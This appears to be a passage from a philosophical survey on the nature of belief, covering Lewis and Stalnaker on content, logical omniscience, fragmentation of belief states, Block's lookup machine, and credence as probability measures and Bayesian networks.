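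Lewis excludes such interpretations by preferring contents that involve fairly *natural* properties, whose instances really resemble one another. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Being dry is less natural than these but much more natural than being dret. Lewis allows that the properties people believe themselves to have may be far from fundamental, "but not too far".

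### Whether naturalness requires inner words

Hilary Putnam argued that it is too easy to interpret a theory's words so that the theory comes out true. Any consistent theory has such an interpretation if its predicates can stand for any collection of things, however arbitrary. Lewis developed his constraint in reply, requiring the predicates to stand for reasonably natural properties. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker argues that this constraint fits badly with Lewis's neutrality about whether beliefs involve inner sentences.

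The constraint applies to predicates, so it is clear how to use it when there are sentences to interpret, but not when there is only a pattern of dispositions. Stalnaker considers requiring instead that some theory with natural predicates could describe a person's set of open worlds. He thinks this would not solve the problem about adjusting desires, and Piotr's case suggests he is right. Being wet is about as natural as being dry, so the swapped interpretation would meet the requirement. Stalnaker concludes that Lewis's approach depends more on a linguistic picture of thought than Lewis realised. He thinks Lewis should have accepted that a person's causal relations to her environment help determine what she believes.

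Stalnaker also thinks the view commits Lewis to meaning holism. If the correct interpretation of an inner theory is the one that comes closest to making the whole theory true, then the whole theory helps determine what each word means.

Schwarz replied in a 2004 blog post, *Stalnaker on Lewis on Intentionality*, that this was never Lewis's theory of thought. The paper that Stalnaker relies on is about interpreting language. Lewis says at the start that it would be better to begin with beliefs and desires, and in a footnote he refers readers to another paper for how to do so. In that other paper, according to Schwarz, Lewis does use a causal constraint, namely that what perception adds to a person's beliefs depends mainly on what causes the perception. A 2006 comment under the post, apparently by Schwarz, gives this constraint less weight. It suggests that a person learns from perception roughly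 that she has had a certain experience, and that what she should conclude from the experience then depends more on what it would be reasonable to believe.

Schwarz's reply answers the charge of meaning holism, which rests on the assumption that Lewis was interpreting an inner theory, but it does not explain how to apply the naturalness constraint without inner predicates. A holist could apply the constraint to whole interpretations. To prefer "Piotr wants to be dry" to "Piotr wants to be dret", an interpreter needs words for both properties, but Piotr does not need any inner words. However, the interpreter would then have to judge how natural an entire belief state's content is, which is harder than comparing two properties.

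Stalnaker agrees with Lewis about the direction of explanation. He says that even if mental representations are sentences, we should expect a holistic explanation of how those sentences get their content. An atomist could accept this, since how sentences get their content does not settle whether each core belief has its own sentence.

### Whether content can be independent of role

Margolis and Laurence think Lewis's argument from rationality begs the question, because it assumes that functional role determines content. They say the argument shows at most that a state must play a rational role to *be* a belief that p. An atomist can say that a state's role makes it a belief instead of a desire, while its causal connections to the world make it about p. They add that many mental processes are neither rational nor irrational. When someone recognises a face, for example, one state leads to another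 because of what the states represent, but it would be odd to call this good reasoning.

In *Mental content and functional role*, Schwarz argues that a state's type and content cannot be determined independently. A desire for coffee typically leads a person to do whatever she believes will get her coffee. Suppose a state has exactly this role, but its causal history gives it the content that horses can fly. It is not a desire, belief or hope that horses can fly, because it only makes her seek out coffee. It is not a desire for coffee either, because it has the wrong content. Schwarz concludes that no such state could exist, and that the best explanation is that a state's role limits what its content can be.

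An atomist can explain why such a state would be unlikely. If coffee causes a certain inner word, that word will appear in the woman's belief that the café sells coffee. A desire containing the same word will combine with this belief and send her to the café, so her inner words will usually stand for the things that her actions get her. But if causal history alone determines content, her words could in principle stand for something else, and the atomist would have to say that a woman who spends her mornings finding and enjoying coffee really wants horses to fly. This is good reason to think that role partly determines content, as Lewis held, though the case of Mary's identical counterpart on the other planet suggests that role is not the only thing that matters.

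### Beliefs that make no sense of anything

Smithies, Lennon and Samuels (2022), in *Delusions and Madmen*, argue that people could have beliefs without being even minimally rational. They do not base this claim on psychological experiments. In one well-known experiment, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Smithies and colleagues accept that people who make such mistakes still reason well enough to be minimally rational.

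Smithies and colleagues begin their argument with the Capgras delusion, in which people say that someone close to them, often a spouse, has been replaced by an impostor. Some become hostile to the supposed impostor, while others go on living with him as though nothing had happened. Smithies and colleagues think both groups believe what they say, because they say it sincerely and feel convinced of it.

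They then imagine a patient who has the same feeling of conviction, but in whom it plays no sensible role in speech, reasoning or action. Next they imagine someone whose beliefs are all like this, and finally a whole species of such creatures. They hold that these creatures would still have beliefs, because being disposed to feel convinced that p is enough for believing that p. Lewis can accept that a single such individual has beliefs, because its inner states play the normal role in other members of its species, but he cannot accept this of a whole species in which no member's states play that role.

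If Smithies and colleagues are right, a belief's content cannot depend on what makes best sense of its effects. An account based on inner words is less vulnerable to their argument, because husbands might cause an inner word for husbands even in someone who never uses that word in a sensible inference.

Schwarz, in *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, denies that the first patient believes what she feels convinced of. As he describes her, she recognises her husband, is happy to see him and remembers things they have done together. She does not believe that an impostor has ever taken the place of an abducted person. She just feels convinced, when she considers the matter, that someone has abducted and replaced her husband. Schwarz says that if she noticed this feeling, she ought to find it weird rather than conclude that she believes her husband has been replaced.

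He also asks what could give the feeling its content in the thoroughly mad cases. The concept of red might get its content from experiences of red, but it is hard to see how a feeling could be about someone's husband if it has no suitable connection to perception or to other thoughts. Smithies and colleagues suggest that content might depend on both conscious experience and causal relations to the environment, but do not develop a theory.

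The first objection seems stronger, since a causal theory might answer the second. People often have convictions they decline to endorse, such as a feeling on the way to the airport that they have left the oven on. If someone has checked the oven, makes no plans based on its being on, and would bet heavily that it is off, we would normally say she has a nagging feeling rather than a belief. Schwarz suggests a weaker version of the argument, on which beliefs need rational connections to other mental states but not to behaviour. This would still conflict with Lewis's view, but it would allow beliefs to make sense in relation to one another.

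### Field's argument for structure

In a 1986 response to *Inquiry*, Hartry Field argued that we need to ascribe more structure to mental states than sets of possible worlds provide. His two reasons were that this structure enters naturally into explanations of behaviour, and that without it we could not explain systematically how mental states come to represent the sets of worlds they do.

The second reason is a challenge to any account that starts with the whole state. A person could be in an enormous number of belief states, each with its own set of open worlds. A theory that listed the content of each one would explain nothing, and the list would be too long to complete. A theory of inner words can do better, because a few thousand words and some rules for combining them would determine the content of every state.

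Field's argument shows that belief states need some structure, but they could have structure without having a separate part for each belief. The height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature, and one simple rule covers every height, yet no section of the mercury carries just the information that the temperature is above 10 degrees. Belief states are much more complicated, so they need more than one quantity that can vary. A map has many, and its scale and orientation give a systematic way to work out what any arrangement of marks on it represents. Field's argument is therefore good against holists who treat the belief state as a featureless whole, but weaker as an argument for atomism.

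In *Functionalism and the nature of propositions*, Schwarz also compares propositions to the numbers on a temperature scale. An object's temperature can be given as 12 in Celsius or about 54 in Fahrenheit, and it would be confused to ask which number it really is. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the things people believe are really sets of worlds or some equivalent mathematical objects. On this view, propositions are a way of measuring a person's state, so they need not correspond one by one to items in her head.

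### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without thinking. People converse with it by typing, for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The list would be far too long for anyone to build the machine, but it would be finite. Block thought such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, since its programmers had done all the thinking.

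If having beliefs is just behaving as though one had them, the machine has beliefs. It says that the tram is late, gives reasons, and changes its answer when someone shows that the reasons are bad. It would have done equally well in any other conversation. A holist who looks only at behaviour has to accept that it has beliefs, which most people find very hard to believe.

Stalnaker's requirement that beliefs indicate facts would exclude the machine as described, because its states do not depend on whether any tram is late. But we can give it a camera and a body, and replace the conversations with a list of sensible movements for every possible series of images. Some of its states would then depend on whether a tram is late.

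It is also not enough to require, with Lewis, an inner state that causes behaviour and changes in response to perception. The machine has such a state, made up of its list and its current place in the list. If a state's role is just which inputs lead to which outputs, this state plays the role of a system of beliefs and desires. Anyone who wants to exclude the machine must also say something about how the state produces behaviour. Schwarz, in *Stalnaker against internalism*, reads Stalnaker as accepting something like this. On Schwarz's reading, ascribing beliefs to someone characterises her behaviour, her relations to her surroundings, and the functional architecture behind her behaviour.

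One plausible requirement for belief is that a single piece of stored information guide many kinds of behaviour. Suppose a machine looks up its answer to each question in a list, and a technician changes one line so that it gives the time of the last tram as ten instead of nine. If asked when to set off for the tram, the machine will still give its old answer, which comes from a different line. But if a woman comes to remember the time as ten, she will set off later, give her friends different advice and be surprised when the stop is deserted at half past nine.

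A map meets this requirement as well as a set of sentences does, because moving one bridge on it changes every route that crosses the river there. A holist can therefore deny that Block's machine has beliefs without requiring a separate vehicle for each belief. Her view then depends partly on what is inside people's heads. If neuroscientists discovered that people worked like Block's machine, she would have to conclude that nobody believes anything. This is not a serious risk, since no brain could hold the machine's list.

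## Beliefs that fail to follow from one another

Robert Stalnaker models the content of a belief state as a set of possible worlds. On this model, a person believes everything that follows from what she believes, however long the proof (*closure*), and she believes every truth of logic and mathematics (*logical omniscience*). Both consequences seem plainly false, so holists who use the model have to explain why people seem to fall so far short of them.

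### Why the model implies closure

On Stalnaker's model, someone believes that p when p is true in every world they leave open. If q follows from p, then q is also true in all those worlds, so they believe q too. They also believe anything that follows from several of their beliefs together, since it is true in every world where those beliefs are all true. This is why the woman who heard rain on the roof could not learn that the café was closed without also coming to believe that the trams were running.

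The model also treats propositions that are true in the same worlds as identical. Both 2 + 2 = 4 and 34 × 34 = 1156 are true in every possible world, so they count as one proposition, the set of all worlds. As Stanley puts it, there is only one mathematical truth, and we all know it because we all know that 0 = 0. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, points out that anyone who believes anything then believes every necessary truth. It also follows that nobody has ever held a false mathematical belief, because everything follows from a necessary falsehood and nobody believes everything.

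People fail to fit the model in both ways. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan tells a true story about a friend who was watching television when the power to the house went out. The friend decided to go upstairs and check email on the computer instead, and didn't remember that computers need electricity until after flipping the switch. The friend believed all the premises but had not drawn the conclusion. Or suppose Omar knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but has no idea whether 34 × 34 is 1156 or 1166. On Stalnaker's model, he cannot know that 2 + 2 = 4 without also knowing that 34 × 34 = 1156.

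These failures affect what people do as well as what we say about them. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Watson would be sensible to look at the note, but he would have no reason to if he already believed every truth of logic.

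Stalnaker knew of these counterexamples to treating the contents of beliefs as sets of possible worlds. Yablo (2011), in *Attitudes, the Pragmatic Theory*, describes the conflict between them and Stalnaker's account of content as a dilemma. Our judgments about particular people suggest that contents are very fine-grained, since someone can believe that the Pope will arrive in a fortnight without believing that he will arrive in a couple of weeks. But if beliefs get their content from the conditions they vary with, as Stalnaker held, then a belief that varies with one condition also varies with any other condition that holds in exactly the same worlds. Stalnaker admitted that the counterexamples would have refuted him if he had proposed sets of worlds merely to systematise our intuitions about belief. Because he had an independent argument for them, he looked for another way to explain the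 counterexamples.

### What separate sentences explain

Atomists avoid both problems easily. Egan's friend could have had one inner sentence meaning that the power was out and another meaning that the computer needed power, without a third meaning that the computer would not work. Omar can likewise store "2 + 2 = 4" without storing "34 × 34 = 1156", because these are different sentences even though they are true in the same worlds.

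Atomists still have to explain why people miss so few of the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who believes that it is sunny and windy does not need to work out that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show why atomists cannot explain this by saying that a person believes whatever *obviously* follows from anything she believes. A long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. On this view, someone who believes the first line also believes the second, and therefore the third, and eventually a conclusion that mathematicians took years to reach.

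An atomist can stop this chain by counting as tacit beliefs only what follows quickly from *stored* sentences. The second line of the proof would then be a tacit belief, but it could not produce further tacit beliefs until she stored it. This is an advantage of distinguishing core beliefs from tacit ones, though the criterion still gives the wrong result for Nadia and the last bus.

Separate storage also doesn't explain why Egan's friend missed such an easy conclusion. In one of his posts on reasoning, Schwarz notes that a person with sentences in her belief and desire boxes still has to search them. To decide whether to take an umbrella, she must find "It is raining" and "If I take an umbrella, I don't get wet" among her beliefs, find "I don't get wet" among her desires, and work out what to do. Elga and Rayo cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that creatures like us need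 quick, incomplete searches of memory because a complete search would take too long. Atomism therefore allows for missed conclusions, but we need a theory of memory search to predict which ones people will miss.

### Information about words

Stalnaker's first reply, the *metalinguistic* reply, is that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant of what some words or symbols express. This works well in some cases. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to.

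Stalnaker would say something similar about Omar. Omar believes the one necessary proposition, as everyone does, but he doesn't know that "34 × 34 = 1156" expresses it. The symbols could have meant something else, so it is contingent that they express a truth, and Omar can leave open worlds in which they don't.

Speaks objects that the ignorant person may know what the sentence means. Suppose a schoolgirl understands a sentence stating Fermat's last theorem, that no whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two other whole numbers raised to that power, but has never heard whether it is true. She believes that the sentence has this meaning. Since the theorem holds in every world, the sentence is true in every world in which it has this meaning. By closure, she therefore believes that the sentence is true, which is the belief Stalnaker wanted to say she lacked.

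Stalnaker could answer that she doesn't fully grasp what the sentence expresses and knows only what its parts mean and how they combine. But this answer faces another version of the problem, which he took from Lawrence Powers, Saul Kripke and Hartry Field. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that the system's rules lead only from truths to truths. These are facts about symbols, as Stalnaker requires, and it follows from them that every theorem expresses a truth. If she knows everything that follows from what she knows, then she knows of every theorem that it expresses a truth. Stalnaker accepted that nobody knows this of every theorem, and concluded that the metalinguistic reply was not enough by itself.

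Field also argued that the reply cannot explain what people do. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) reports his example of two mathematically untrained people. One believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with only a straightedge and compass, and the other believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are necessarily false. But the first person will get out a compass and the second coloured pencils, and Field doubts that different attitudes to *sentences* could explain this.

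A holist might say that the first person has a contingent belief about what she will see, such as that a protractor will show three angles of 20 degrees when she has finished. That belief would explain why she reaches for the compass. But she would not be satisfied with a slightly inaccurate construction, and it is hard to describe her aim without saying that she is trying to trisect the angle.

Mistakes in chess seem to have even less to do with words. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz imagines making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him two moves later. Someone could explain that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, leaving Schwarz only two replies, each of which leads to checkmate. Schwarz would already have known all of this. He had a similar experience when he taught his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is.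 A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. He says she could not have replied at any step that she hadn't known that, even about the symbols. He concludes that in such cases people have the information they need but have not put it together.

### More than one belief state

Stalnaker's second reply, which he shares with David Lewis, is *fragmentation*. One person can have several belief states that guide different parts of her behaviour and need not agree. Lewis used himself as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so if he had a single belief state, its set of open worlds would be empty.

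One response is to keep a single belief state and let it include impossible worlds. Egan replies that Lewis did not act like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. Egan supposes that Lewis pointed one way for north when he was walking along the street and another way when he was on the train, and that he was consistent on each occasion. Lewis seems to have had two ordinary maps rather than one impossible map. Egan borrows an image from Seth Yalcin, who turned Frank Ramsey's "map by which we steer" into an atlas from which people select maps.

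Fragmentation is useful even when a person's beliefs are consistent. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) describes Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it.

It is hard to say what Jack believed before anyone asked him. If he had a single belief state that excluded every world in which someone else lived in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if it left some of those worlds open, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo propose an *access table*, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available to him there.

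| Jack's situation | Worlds left open by the state that guides him | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He has the name and needs the apartment | Only worlds in which Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H | He answers at once |
| He has the apartment and needs the name | Worlds in which people with various names live in 23-H | He cannot answer |

In a similar example from Egan, Lucille cannot recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she immediately recognises the answer. In the case of Egan's friend in the thunderstorm, too, information about the computer's power supply was available for answering questions about power cuts but played no part in the decision to go upstairs.

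Jack's case is as much a problem for simple atomism as for simple holism. If he has stored a sentence that means that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he has that sentence whichever question he hears. Elga and Rayo compare memory to telephone directories. An ordinary directory and a reverse directory, which lists subscribers by number instead of by name, contain the same entries, but finding out whose number something is would take hours with the ordinary one. Both store each fact separately, so separate storage does not explain the difference. An atomist can explain Jack's case by how his memory is organised, but then a holist can do the same.

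A list of someone's belief states is not enough to predict what she will do. For example, a witness might confidently pick a thin man with a beard out of a line-up but help a police artist draw a fat man without one. A second witness might do the reverse. Both have the same two belief states, so to predict what each will do, we also need to know when each state guides her behavior. Knowing the time and place may not be enough to work this out. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games, so different states guide his moves and his advice at the same time.

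This flexibility makes it easy to cheat by giving someone a new belief state for every occasion. A theorist who does this can fit any behaviour, but she is only redescribing what the person does. Elga and Rayo recommend that the situations in an access table be fine-grained enough to capture the person's rational behaviour, but coarse-grained enough for the table to describe it systematically. This advice is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the theorist's judgment.

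Fragmentation also complicates the holist's account of belief reports. Stalnaker's rule is that a person believes that p if p is true throughout at least one of her belief states. By this rule, Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H even while he fails to think of her name. Elga and Rayo find the rule tempting but too simple. They suggest that we can properly say someone believes something if her access table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily expect of someone who believes it. Whether a belief report is correct would then depend on the whole table, and in a case like Jack's there might be no definite answer.

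### Omniscience inside each fragment

If a belief state is divided into fragments, each a set of worlds, the beliefs within each fragment are still closed under entailment. Dividing it also doesn't help with necessary truths, which are true in every world and so are believed in every fragment. Schwarz notes in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that Stalnaker therefore has to combine his two replies. On the combined view, the logic student knows some facts about the axioms in one fragment and others in another, and she discovers a theorem by bringing them together.

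Bjerring and Tang argue that the combined view still implies that people know more than they do. Suppose that in a single fragment the student knows that two sentences are true, and also knows a couple of simple rules of inference. Every sentence that can be derived from those two by applying the rules any number of times is then true in all the worlds that the fragment leaves open. So, on the combined view, she knows that all of these sentences are true, including some that she could never work out.

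Stalnaker could avoid this by dividing her mind so finely that the two sentences and the rules never appear in the same fragment. But that would leave unexplained how people draw easy conclusions. Bjerring and Tang imagine someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains. If his mind can be fragmented without limit, we have no reason to expect him to conclude that Rome has many fountains.

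Elga and Rayo try to allow for competence without omniscience by tying what a person can access to what she is paying attention to. She can attend to a complicated sentence without attending to all its parts, just as she can attend to a forest but not each tree. When her attention shifts to one of the parts, she can access the obvious logical facts about it. As she follows a proof, the information she can access changes step by step, and she doesn't reach the end until she has gone through these changes. Bjerring and Tang think their objection applies to this theory too. Still, the theory seems better than Stalnaker's at describing what happens when someone works through a proof.

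Schwarz doubts that fragmentation explains mistakes in chess. When he chooses a bad move, he takes into account both the rules and the positions of the pieces, so the relevant facts don't seem to be in separate compartments. In *Logical omniscience*, he adds that people can usually combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this limit, because they describe which facts are available together, not how much work it takes to use them.

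### Questions and finer contents

Another way to keep the possible-worlds model is to make belief relative to a question. Yalcin (2008) argues for this in *Modality and Inquiry*, where he treats a question as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. For example, the question whether it is raining divides them into those with rain and those without. A person believes an answer to a question, and she may have no belief about something that follows from her answer if it answers a question she cannot yet raise.

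Suppose William III of England believed in 1700 that he would not fight a war with France. It follows that he would not fight a *nuclear* war with France, but it seems wrong to say he believed this. He distinguished worlds with a war from worlds without one, but he didn't distinguish nuclear wars from others. Stalnaker gives a similar example of a child who could tell a doctor from a bus driver but not from a nurse.

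Appealing to questions does not help with Omar's case. The question whether 34 × 34 is 1156 has the same answer in every world, so it doesn't divide the worlds, and neither does the question whether 2 + 2 is 4. To tell the two questions apart, Yalcin's approach would need something besides the division of worlds, such as the words that express the questions. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, argue more generally that the approach solves some problems of omniscience but faces closely related ones. Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, raises the same objection to Daniel Hoek's version, which treats a belief state as a web of questions and answers, and adds that Hoek ties belief too rigidly to action.

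Holists can also replace sets of possible worlds with finer-grained contents. Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, replaces worlds with smaller *states*, such as the rain's falling or the café's being open. A *truthmaker* for a sentence is a state that makes it true and is wholly relevant to its truth. The content of "It is raining or the café is open" thus includes both the rain's falling and the café's being open.

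Jago treats a person's total belief state as a set of states. The person believes that p if and only if every state in the set has a part that makes p true, and every state that makes p true is part of some state in the set. Suppose she believes only that it is raining. The café's being open makes "It is raining or the café is open" true, but it is not part of any state in the set. So she does not believe that it is raining or the café is open, although this follows from what she believes.

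The model also allows for the mistake in the thunderstorm. Suppose Egan's friend believes that the power is out, and that either the power is not out or the computer will not work. One state that makes both beliefs true is that the power is out and the computer will not work. Another is that the power is both out and not out, an impossible state that the model permits. The second state does not include the computer failing, so the friend need not believe that it will fail.

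Belief in Jago's model is still closed under some inferences. Anyone who believes that it is sunny and windy also believes that it is sunny, and anyone who believes two things separately also believes their conjunction. Anyone who believes a sentence also believes whatever certain rules make equivalent to it, as "It is not sunny or windy" is equivalent to "It is not sunny and it is not windy". Even equivalences of this kind are hard to see when the sentences are long enough.

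Jago's model shows that fine-grained content is compatible with holism. He starts from a total belief state and counts individual beliefs as parts of its content, without saying anything about inner sentences. But a holist who uses the model needs a new account of what gives beliefs their content. Schwarz says that fine-grained objects that could serve as the contents of beliefs are easy to find, and that the tricky part is explaining why a person's belief has one of them instead of another. An atomist can answer that it depends on which sentence the person has stored. Stalnaker's account of content cannot distinguish between conditions that hold in the same worlds, because they also occur together in the environment.

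### Whether separate vehicles come back

Fragmentation replaces one belief state with several, but each state still represents a great deal at once, so the view is not a retreat to atomism. Even if Lewis had stored his two views of Princeton in different parts of his brain, each would have been a map of the town, not a vehicle for the single belief that Nassau Street runs east–west.

Schwarz argues in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that beliefs stored in different places need not be fragmented, at least if a person's beliefs are whatever best explains her behaviour. For fragmentation, some of her actions must be best explained by supposing that she takes p to be the case, and others by supposing that she doesn't, and it must be impossible to explain the difference by a change of mind. If a man eating a steak tells us that he is a vegetarian, we would first wonder whether he meant something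 unusual by the word. Schwarz finds fragmentation much more plausible for a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected and who can correctly point to an object while sincerely saying he has no idea where it is.

Access to information also does not require a stored item for each fact. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy about ordering books. As long as a book arrives quickly, the buyer may not care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it to order. An access table likewise describes what someone can do with information and leaves open how her brain makes this possible.

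Other philosophers use "fragmentation" for a claim about storage. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, start by asking how people store their beliefs, and contrast a belief box with a single connected web. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which, as its title suggests, concerns how people process their representations. Behaviour can be fragmented even when storage is not. For example, Jack might have one representation of his building that is easy to search by name but hard to search by apartment.

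The holist's position is weaker for mathematical beliefs. Schwarz points out that if every calculation joined two fragments, almost every mathematical belief a person has would need its own fragment. A holist who accepted this would posit nearly as many belief states as an atomist posits stored sentences, most of them only to avoid the problem of closure. She would do better to say that people can have information in a form that is hard to use. A chess player may see the whole board and still need time to find the checkmate, whether he represents the position as a picture or as a list of sentences.

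## Credence as one probability measure or many separate states

In Stalnaker's model of belief, the woman who hears rain on the roof either leaves a world open or rules it out, but confidence comes in degrees. She may think some open worlds likelier than others, and she may not have completely dismissed the worlds that the model treats as ruled out, since the noise could be pigeons. Holists allow for this by giving every world a weight. The weights add up to 1, and her credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A function that assigns numbers to propositions in this way is a *probability measure*. Holists about credence think that a person has one state with such a measure as its content, and that "she is fairly sure the trams are running" describes one aspect of that state.

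### Weights on the eight worlds

Suppose the woman weights her eight worlds like this.

| World | Rain | Trams running | Café open | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.3 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 0.02 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 0.02 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 0.02 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 0.02 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0.02 |

The trams are running in worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6, so her credence that they are running is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.74. Her credence in rain is 0.92, and her credence that the café is open is 0.64. The weights also determine her credence in each of the other 253 propositions. Any seven of the weights are enough to determine all these credences, because the eight weights must sum to 1.

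If she sees a tram go by, she can rule out worlds 3, 4, 7 and 8. The remaining weights add up to 0.74, so she divides each by 0.74 so that they total 1 again. Bayesians, who follow this approach, call the procedure *conditionalisation*. Her credence in rain rises to about 0.95, while her credence that the café is open falls to about 0.57. It falls because her flatmate went out without a coat, which suggested that he could take a tram or sit in the café. Now that she knows he could have taken a tram, she has less reason to think the café is open.

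The weights make it harder to say what she believes outright. She has not ruled out any of the eight worlds, so by Stalnaker's rule she would believe only what is true in all of them. One alternative is that she believes whatever she gives a high enough credence. Elizabeth Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, lists versions of this view that put the threshold at 1, at a lower number, at a vague point, or at a point that varies with context. With a threshold of 0.91, the woman believes that it is raining (0.92) and that the trams are running or the café is open (0.96), but she doesn't believe the conjunction of the two (0.90).

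With a threshold, holists therefore need not claim that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. The threshold does not help with mathematics, because mathematical truths hold in every world, so even Omar has a credence of 1 in them. A fixed threshold is also hard to reconcile with the ticket holder who is 0.9999 confident of losing and still treats the matter as open.

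### Storing a measure

An atomist might say that the woman has a separate state for each of her 256 credences, but the number of states soon becomes impossibly large as the number of questions grows. A holist who thinks her brain contains a list of weights faces a similar problem. Twenty yes-or-no questions give 1,048,576 worlds, so the list would need 1,048,575 numbers, and each further question would roughly double its length.

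Computer scientists avoid such lists by using *Bayesian networks*. A network records which questions bear directly on which others. Whether the café is open might depend directly on whether the owner is ill and whether it is a public holiday, but not on whether the library has reopened. For each question, the network contains the probability of a "yes" given each combination of answers to the questions it directly depends on. If each of the twenty questions depends directly on at most two others, it has at most four such combinations, so the network needs at most 80 numbers. These are enough to calculate the weight of any of the million worlds by multiplying twenty probabilities, one for the answer to each question.

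A network needs fewer numbers only when some of the questions do not bear directly on each other. The woman's three questions all do, so a network for them still needs seven numbers. It might contain her credence in rain, 0.92, and her *conditional* credences that the trams are running, which are about 0.76 if it is raining and 0.5 if it is not. The other four numbers would be for the café. The network does not contain her credence that the trams are running. To get it, she would have to multiply 0.92 by 0.76 and 0.08 by 0.5, then add the results, which gives about 0.74.

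Another woman might store the same measure with the trams first, so that she has a number for the trams and has to calculate her credence in rain. The two women would accept the same bets and make the same plans. It would be odd to say that only the second is 74 per cent confident that the trams are running, just because only she stores that number.

Most of the credences we could ascribe to either woman have no vehicle of their own, although some conditional ones do. A relaxed atomist could call each woman's stored numbers her core credences, but most of them would not be degrees of confidence in a single proposition. For example, "0.76 that the trams are running, if it is raining" relates two propositions. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no single proposition has a probability that always equals the corresponding conditional probability. So an atomist can't treat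 every number in the network as a degree of belief in some stored sentence.

### What preferences can fix

Nothing so far explains why a person's state of mind should correspond to numbers at all. Bowen (2023) writes in *Comparative Beliefs and Imprecise Credences* that "we don't literally have little numbers attached to our beliefs". The traditional answer is that the numbers come from the person's preferences. Bets for money are a crude way to find these numbers, since she may dislike gambling or value each extra dollar less than the last. In 1926 Frank Ramsey described a method that does not assume that money has a constant value.

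Suppose the woman likes coffee better than tea, and tea better than water. Ramsey would begin with something she doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If she does not mind whether she gets coffee on heads and water on tails or the other way round, her credence in heads must be one half. Ramsey can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between having tea for certain and tossing the coin for coffee or water, the value of tea is halfway between the other two. Continuing in this way gives a scale with water at 0 and coffee at 1. She then considers a gamble that gives her coffee if it is raining and water if it is not. If the gamble is worth as much to her as something at 0.92 on the scale, her credence in rain is 0.92.

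Ramsey's method depends on a *representation theorem*, which shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent her as choosing whatever has the highest expected value relative to some probability measure. One such condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Leonard Savage published another theorem in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey based a different theory on a theorem by Ethan Bolker in the 1960s. The three theories differ in what kinds of things she compares and in how far her preferences determine the probability measure.

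| Theory | What she compares | What her preferences fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Outcomes, and gambles on whether propositions are true | One measure, and a scale of value with an arbitrary zero and unit |
| Savage | Acts, each with an outcome for every state of the world | The same, if each outcome is worth as much in one state as in another |
| Jeffrey | Propositions, as pieces of news she would like or dislike | Usually many measures, each with its own scale of value |

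The condition in Savage's theory matters because the value of many things depends on the circumstances. If ten dollars is worth more to the woman when it is raining, because she could take a taxi, she will pay more for a bet on rain. A higher credence in rain could also explain this, and we cannot tell from her preferences between acts which explanation is right.

Jeffrey's theory leaves more open, because the same preferences can fit different probabilities and values. Suppose a woman thinks that the trams are as likely to be running as not, and values the news that they are running at 1 and the news that they are not at −1. We can multiply the probability of each possibility by a factor that increases with its value, and divide the value by the same factor. With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, her confidence that the trams are running becomes 0.75, and the values become two thirds and −2. The expected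 value of her situation is 0 both before and after the change. This rescaling works with any number of worlds, and it never changes which news she would prefer to hear. It fails only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her.

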